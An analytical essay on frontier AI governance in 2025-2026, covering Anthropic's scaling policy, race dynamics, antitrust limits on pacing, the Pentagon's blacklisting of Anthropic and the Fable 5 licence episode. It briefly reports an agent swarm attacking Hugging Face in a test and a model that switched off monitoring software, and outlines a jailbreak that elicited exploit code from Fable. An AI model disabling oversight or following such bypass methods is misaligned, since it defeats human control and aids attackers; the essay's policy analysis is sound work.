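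### Threshold, test, safeguard

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has four. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The other three cover new kinds of such weapons, models that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and models that automate research.

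The company then has to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release new models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says he ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was weaker than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's rules at the time would have required better protection against theft and filters on dangerous answers. If the company couldn't provide these at once, it would have had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

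The threshold for automated research is harder to test. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. Doubling is a demanding standard. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Since July, AI help that only offsets a slowdown from other causes has not counted. That exclusion is defensible because Anthropic wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold.

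Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. For the first threshold, Anthropic promises filters at least as strong as its existing ones, controls on who may use the model without filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and protection for the model's weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether the work goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

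Anthropic can also change the rule instead of making an exception to it. The same two people propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company has issued eight revisions since 2023, some of them trivial. An overruled head of safety could still take the concern to colleagues or the public, though. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

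The other two large frameworks have a similar design. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment when a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development when it reaches "Critical". An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

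### When rivals are less careful

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. That month, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the safeguards it expects to manage by itself from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone.

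An appendix sets out how the company will respond to competitors. The first two commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
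| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row is my inference from the other three, and it describes the situation that people usually mean by a race.

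The first commitment can also end too soon. Suppose a highly capable model, like the hospital model, needs ten weeks of repairs and has a careless rival eight weeks behind. If the company stops to make the repairs, it loses its lead after eight weeks, and its duty to wait ends with two weeks of work left. The duty might never arise, because the rival's model, eight weeks away, is arguably coming "soon".

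OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. Its safeguards apply by default, but it may lower them if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI has to confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's wording is looser. The company presents some safeguards as recommendations to the industry, and whether it adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. OpenAI's version seems the easiest to check from outside, because the company must announce when it uses the clause.

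All three clauses make a safety rule depend on what competitors do. If a rival releases a reckless model, a company may owe the public less caution, even if its own model is just as dangerous as before. The companies' reason is that the public faces the combined risk from every developer. According to Anthropic, if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet.

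That could well be true in a particular case, but every company can use the same reasoning. Suppose five companies each create an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 percent. If one company eliminated its risk, 3.9 percent would remain, so each can honestly say that most of the danger comes from the others. If all five leave their risk unchanged for that reason, the total stays at 4.9 percent.

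Anthropic has some protection against abusing this argument. If a comparison with rivals is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must describe its competitors' safeguards and explain how they affected its judgement. It also promises to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are too. These rules do constrain the chief executive. But Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and an executive who wants to release a model will find it easy to believe that a secretive competitor is close.

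The law doesn't necessarily prevent a company from loosening its policy either. Anthropic handles California's requirements in a separate compliance document. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that this amounts to one submission for the law and another "for real".

### China as a reason for caution and for speed

Most of the competitors in these clauses are other American companies. When dealing with government, the companies talk more about China, and they use it to support different requests. When the White House collected ideas for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted work, arguing in part that Chinese developers didn't face the same limits. Anthropic also cited competition with China, but it asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for a government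 that could test models for national security risks.

Amodei has since made China part of his case for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its export controls.

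The controls matter to the safety argument because they could lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can give up some of it to be more careful. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also argues for extending the lead to give the country more time to manage the risks. But a lead only makes caution possible, and someone still has to choose safety over another product launch.

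Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide time without giving up the American lead. In November he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If America slowed by a year or two and China didn't, the lead would be gone before the work was finished. Export controls might make up the difference, and a slower frontier would give Chinese companies less to copy, but nobody has shown that these would add up to a year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and resume slowly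 if negotiations failed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed the last of these. This is a stronger commitment than any in the company's policy. Outside the situations listed there, Anthropic promises only to consider stopping. In a crisis, Amodei and the board would decide whether to follow his statement or the policy.

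His argument about China has weak points. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. How much risk a company should accept to prevent such a lead depends partly on how large it would have to be, and in which abilities, to produce military domination. China's *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, interpreted the September proposal as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American hegemony. The newspaper had its own reasons for that interpretation, but it is an easy one to reach when a plan combines talks with export controls.

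### Anthropic's delay

Amodei had changed his mind about speed by September because AI was helping to build its successors much faster and because, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He also thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study.

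In the November essay, he announced the steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable.

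Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment, so that its models behave as people intend, and better protection against the theft of their weights. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to this work and that more than 100 others were to follow, including some who led work on capabilities. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied in January.

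WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that he described. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

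Both descriptions can be right because Amodei was counting the time one company loses on one training run, while Lifland was estimating how much later the world will get dangerous AI. Anthropic and everyone else continue their research during the delay. On Lifland's estimate, a 42-day delay gives the public about 5 to 7 percent of that time, or two to three extra days. WPXI also reports that METR, the independent evaluator, had just found Anthropic improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the previous year's pace, a company that stopped for six weeks would still do 92 weeks of work, measured at the old pace, in the other 46.

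The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using their previous best model, which is only slightly worse. That delay is useful, but it is only a third of the shorter period Amodei hoped for.

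### Whether a cheap delay is evidence of separation

A delay that does little for the public could still be expensive for the company, and the expense is better evidence of motive than the public benefit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays" in launching models. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October before its public share sale, had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, accepts that the delay is real because a false statement in the prospectus could have legal consequences.

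The same commentary points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Anthropic had also released two new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the company that day and index funds had to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently weren't alarmed by it.

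Caution can also benefit a company commercially. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company attracts staff and customers by behaving responsibly and its rivals copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. If this works, a modest delay may bring in more money than it costs, and the safety and commercial aims coincide. Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, because leading companies have the most influence but also speed up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces its rivals to race on capabilities as well as safety, and that even the leading safety standard is still far too low.

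The delay is an even weaker test of whether safety can prevail over competition with China. If Anthropic falls six weeks behind OpenAI, the best American model is still about as far ahead of the best Chinese one as before. Pausing general release costs Anthropic revenue, but the company still has the models. As far as anyone has reported, no official asked the company to hurry and no safety body overruled Amodei, who made the decision and can reverse it. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic will give up some sales for safety, but almost none that safety can prevail over a national aim.

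Mythos may be a precedent for a larger sacrifice. Anthropic held it back from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote in October that this probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months, though that is his own estimate. The January decision could also be informative. If OpenAI has released a clearly better model by then, and Anthropic's safety staff say they need another two months, an extension would be hard to explain as marketing. Outsiders would still need to know what the staff had said. Embedded evaluators could tell them, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, and *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, notes that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

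### Acting together

If one company's delay achieves so little, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement with 1,386 signatures, including more than a thousand from the companies' employees, observes that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for jointly slowing automated AI research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that watched each other closely could keep to a slower pace without an outside enforcer. American competition law makes such coordination difficult.

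The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without looking at their effects, and weigh others case by case under the rule of reason. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could classify a joint slowdown as a limit on output, and that a safety justification probably wouldn't save it then. It cites a close precedent from 1978, when the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

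Companies that share the cost of safety research and set their own schedules face much less legal risk than companies that promise each other to slow down. A company doesn't need anyone's permission to delay a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November, but this is the step that helps least.

Amodei's September essay mentioned this problem and suggested that governments mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. The Associated Press reported that a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will have to prove more than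 similar public statements, because executives may say the same thing without having agreed to anything. But the suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage even cautious talks. Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for a waiver, which is true of most testing and research but not of a joint limit on speed.

Opponents of a waiver have a serious point, because a joint slowdown could both reduce the danger and protect the leaders' profits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and The American Conservative expects pacing to produce a cartel that protects Anthropic from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the man asking everyone to slow down runs the company that is currently winning. A narrow waiver with a government official present, published terms and an expiry date would reduce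 the risk of abuse. But it would need a willing government, and President Trump answered the September proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. Amodei now prefers legislation, and says self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone. Fist and colleagues, who aren't sure that pacing is worth its drawbacks, offer a useful criterion for any such law: it should "avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries". A compulsory 60-day wait for every American developer would meet this criterion among those companies, whereas under voluntary delays a company that waits falls behind one that doesn't.

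The same law fails Fist and colleagues' criterion when the competition is between countries, unless China adopts something similar or the American lead is long enough to absorb the delay. They would therefore fund research into verification, so that governments that distrust each other could check compliance with an agreement. Until such verification exists, a president who doesn't want to slow down can cite their criterion as a respectable reason not to, because any American rule can be described as a penalty on the more cautious country.

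## Governments deciding which models may be released

A president who doesn't want to slow AI companies down may still want to control what they sell and to whom. In early 2026 the American government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on the military use of its models. In June it forced the company to withdraw its two newest models. Officials cited national security both times, though they wanted fewer restrictions on the models in the first case and more in the second.

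### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Their terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

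Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for weapons work, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic's argument about surveillance was also partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The other part was about civil liberties, because Anthropic thought AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

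The Pentagon replied that a supplier shouldn't decide how an elected government fights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later said the company had told officials to call it in real time if they wanted an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

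The Pentagon argues that officers can't plan properly if they may have to call a company during a battle, and that nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This is persuasive about targets and timing, but less so about whether a model works, because its maker has usually seen more of its failures than the customer has. A company can warn the military about those failures without interfering in command. Anthropic went further and made its judgement a term of the contract. If every supplier did the same, an army could end up fighting under rules that no voter or legislator had approved.

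Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

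### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on nearly every claim. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque inner workings. It also no longer disputed that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the military is running it. The government's remaining justification was its distrust of a company that had criticised it in public, and Lin ruled that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the First Amendment. She noted that Hegseth had also threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, and that the day after the designation Michael had emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

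The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the appeals court covers manipulation of a product by "any person", according to RedState. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this law. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim and worried that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's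 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

The majority had a practical point, since a refusal in the middle of an operation is equally disruptive whether the cause is sabotage or principle. But its reading of the law seems too broad. Most commercial developers train their models to refuse some requests, so an official could choose almost any of them to designate. Anthropic similarly objects in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court also relied on a rather theoretical danger. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that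 the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, but the judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Both rulings were still in effect on November 20. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the designation doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

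Anthropic believed safety required both limits, while Hegseth believed military strength required removing them. Anthropic kept its limits but lost the work, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was talking about a competitor. Anthropic was therefore able to keep to its own judgement about its model, which was separate from the state's aim, but a company that refuses to supply something can't stop the state from buying it elsewhere.

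Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic says the March designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the company went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, so it could evidently bear the loss. A company that depended on one government customer might have given in. Anthropic was also hard to replace. The military used its models in the Iran war even after talks collapsed, and in April the NSA reportedly began using Mythos. A testing institute has nothing comparable to withhold when a minister ignores its advice.

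### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5, which was on public sale, and the more capable Mythos 5. The letter, as quoted by News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

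The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws, which required it to find them first. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon researchers discovered the method and in one case got Fable to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

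Anthropic replied that the flaws found in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow weakness like this, companies could release hardly any new ones.

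Anthropic says every model has such weaknesses. If so, finding one in Fable doesn't show that Fable was unusually dangerous, and it doesn't help an official decide which model to withdraw. The official would need to know how much more an attacker could do with Fable than with other models.

Anthropic's comparison with other models also has a weakness. If a company may release any capability that a competitor's model already has, nobody takes responsibility for the danger the companies create together. Anthropic also accepted that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who had just heard about a narrow jailbreak could reasonably want a few days to check for something worse. But a letter without details made it harder for the company to help check or to fix the fault.

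Commerce eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI, which officials had stopped from publishing reports that month, reviewed the safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available to the public again the next day, as Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

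### Why Commerce ordered the licences

The best-documented explanation for the restrictions is the reported way around the safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the licence letter followed a 24-hour scramble. Commerce dropped the restrictions after Anthropic fixed the problem, which fits this account. Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it offers Claude through its cloud service, which gave it a reason not to cause alarm, but also develops its own AI models.

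Officials may also have wanted more say over who could use the most capable models. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that let developers decide whether to give the government early access. A licence requirement gave officials leverage that the order had not. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. This evidence is circumstantial, because officials worried only about hacking might have done the same things.

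The third possibility is retaliation. Michael had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the Pentagon dispute, and Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity played a part, though his own argument doesn't depend on it. The request to OpenAI counts somewhat against retaliation, as does how quickly Commerce relented, since the Pentagon has kept its designation for months. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, which could reflect hostility or just the fact that Fable was already on the market.

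These explanations are compatible. An official who disliked Anthropic could have believed Amazon's report more readily and checked it less carefully, and a colleague could have seen a chance to gain control over later releases.

### Which aim the licence order served

Anthropic judged that Fable was safe enough to stay on sale. National commercial competition also favoured keeping it on sale, because customers were using an American product. Officials who put security first stopped the sales anyway, which is a counterexample to the idea that a government in a race will never hold back one of its leading companies. The state was more cautious than the developer in this case, though it had been less cautious in the Pentagon dispute.

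However, the order restricted access by nationality, which suited competition as well as security, because keeping powerful tools from foreigners is a familiar way to stay ahead of them. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a French hospital lost it. The restriction may reflect the law more than anyone's intentions. Export law gave Commerce power over foreigners' access, and officials in a hurry used it.

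It was doubtful that export control law gave Commerce even that power. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis pointing out that when a foreigner types a question into a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of the law as unprecedented. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

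The controls did little to reduce the American lead. By CAISI's estimates, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind, so 18 days was 7 to 15 percent of the lead. Even this overstates the loss, because American engineers could keep improving the models. When the controls ended, Lutnick said Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A flaw that took ten weeks to repair, like the one in the hospital model, would have been a harder test of whether officials would keep an American product off the market.

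### A review that developers can decline

Trump had put competition ahead of safety more openly three weeks before the licence order. On May 21 he was due to sign an executive order on AI security, but he rejected it hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says this was reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump explaining that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". According to TechTarget, the draft would reportedly have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release. The order he signed on June 2 asks for no more than 30 days.

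Trump rejected a longer review, which would have served safety, because he thought it would harm the American lead. He gave that reason at the time, which makes it unusually good evidence that competition prevailed over safety. It didn't prevail completely, since he still signed a weaker order, which Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls a fundamental shift from his earlier hands-off approach.

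The order presents security and leadership as supporting each other. It attributes the American lead partly to the refusal to burden companies with regulation, and it promises a cybersecurity effort that will strengthen both national security and "global AI dominance". Like Mahmood's plan, it doesn't say what officials should do if the two conflict over an American model. Since developers take part voluntarily and keep the final decision, officials could only try to persuade them under this order alone.

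The order creates no power to require licences, but Commerce used a different law to require one from Anthropic ten days later. The disclaimer covered only the order's section on frontier models, so it protected companies less than they might have assumed. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the system as voluntary in form but backed by substantial new government machinery. TechTarget adds that companies with federal contracts may have to take part. After June, any developer thinking of declining a review would have had the Fable shutdown in mind.

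One criticism is that the reviewers lack independent oversight. The NSA's director both sets the threshold for covering a model and decides which models meet it, and there are no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standards, and that NIST should publish criteria for partners. These centres don't depend on developers' money, so the proposal would reduce the industry's influence. It would do less to reduce the government's influence, since the centres work under contract to the Defense Department.

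An official confirmed in August that the framework for these reviews was finished but didn't say what was in it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished in September. Some secrecy is sensible, because detailed hacking tests could help attackers. But unless the government publishes at least the general rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials are as strict with a company they like as with one they are fighting in court.

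On September 29, four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic joined five other companies in signing the White House accord on safety controls and audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page accord, which suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. Trump called the approach "self-policing", though the government had taken a model off the market in June. The firm's summary mentions no power for a company's outside auditors or board committee to stop a release.

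Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due in early February 2027. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the force and leads it with Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. None of the four leaders is from CAISI or the Commerce Department. But the force only has to write a report, and it is supposed to consult consumers and religious groups as well as companies.

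### An agency with a statute

Rasser wants Congress to replace these improvised arrangements with a permanent AI security review agency. It would have adequate resources, safeguards against capture, and legal power to impose emergency remedies proportionate to the danger. The United States and its allies would work towards recognising each other's reviews. The agency would treat all developers alike, and Rasser says it shouldn't assume Anthropic's claims about its own fixes are correct.

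If such an agency had received Amazon's findings in June, its testers could have spent the weekend trying the same technique on Fable and two competing models. If all three models had found the same minor flaws, the agency could have given every developer a week to block the technique. If only Fable had written dangerous attack code, the agency could have suspended the model's programming functions for both Americans and foreigners, without affecting people who used it to translate letters. These distinctions weren't possible under Lutnick's licence requirement.

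Critics would expect the industry to capture the agency or the president to politicise it, and there are good grounds for both fears. The FAA came to depend on Boeing's engineers, and Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025. Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, because the government shut down one company's product over another company's unvalidated claim. He sees the design problem as insulating the agency from such pressure better than officials are insulated now.

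He is right that this was a bad way to make the decision, but his reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The June order attracted headlines and a lawsuit almost immediately and lasted 18 days. A captured agency could quietly approve faulty models for years, and the public would probably trust its certificate more than a letter from Lutnick. So the details of the safeguards matter more than the existence of the agency. Recognition by allies looks especially useful, because a president who forced the agency to approve a faulty model would risk losing that recognition, and American companies would then face separate reviews abroad.

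Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Its support is partly self-interested, since large developers can afford such a process more easily than small ones. But Anthropic would be accepting a risk, because the government could use this power against Anthropic's own products.

An agency that reviews models for security might still miss one like the hospital model, which switched off monitoring software without any attacker. To cover such cases, Congress would have to include accidents and loss of control in the agency's remit. The agency probably wouldn't have settled the Pentagon dispute either. That dispute was about what the armed forces may do with a model, and the American safety regulators for nuclear power and aviation have no authority over how the armed forces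 use weapons.

### China and the European Union

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 main risks, beginning with content that violates core socialist values, and requires at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable. This system held back Baidu's Ernie Bot for about six months.

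The Chinese state therefore puts its own judgement above a company's wish to launch quickly, but it mostly judges what the model says. The hospital model could give acceptable answers and still switch off the monitoring software. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so researchers can keep improving a model while the company waits to register it. As in the American licence episode, the delay affects sales more than the country's technical position.

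The European Union doesn't require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks themselves. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine them or order a model off the market. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

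The Commission presented the delay as part of an effort to make European companies more competitive. Keeping the original dates would have been safer, at least for people who might lose a job or receive bad treatment because of a faulty system, and the proposal put competitiveness first. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, so even a cautious regulator might have postponed the rules. The proposal kept the main duties for developers of frontier models. Most of those developers are American or Chinese, so Europe could be strict with them without much harm to its own industry.

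## Incident response at home and between rivals

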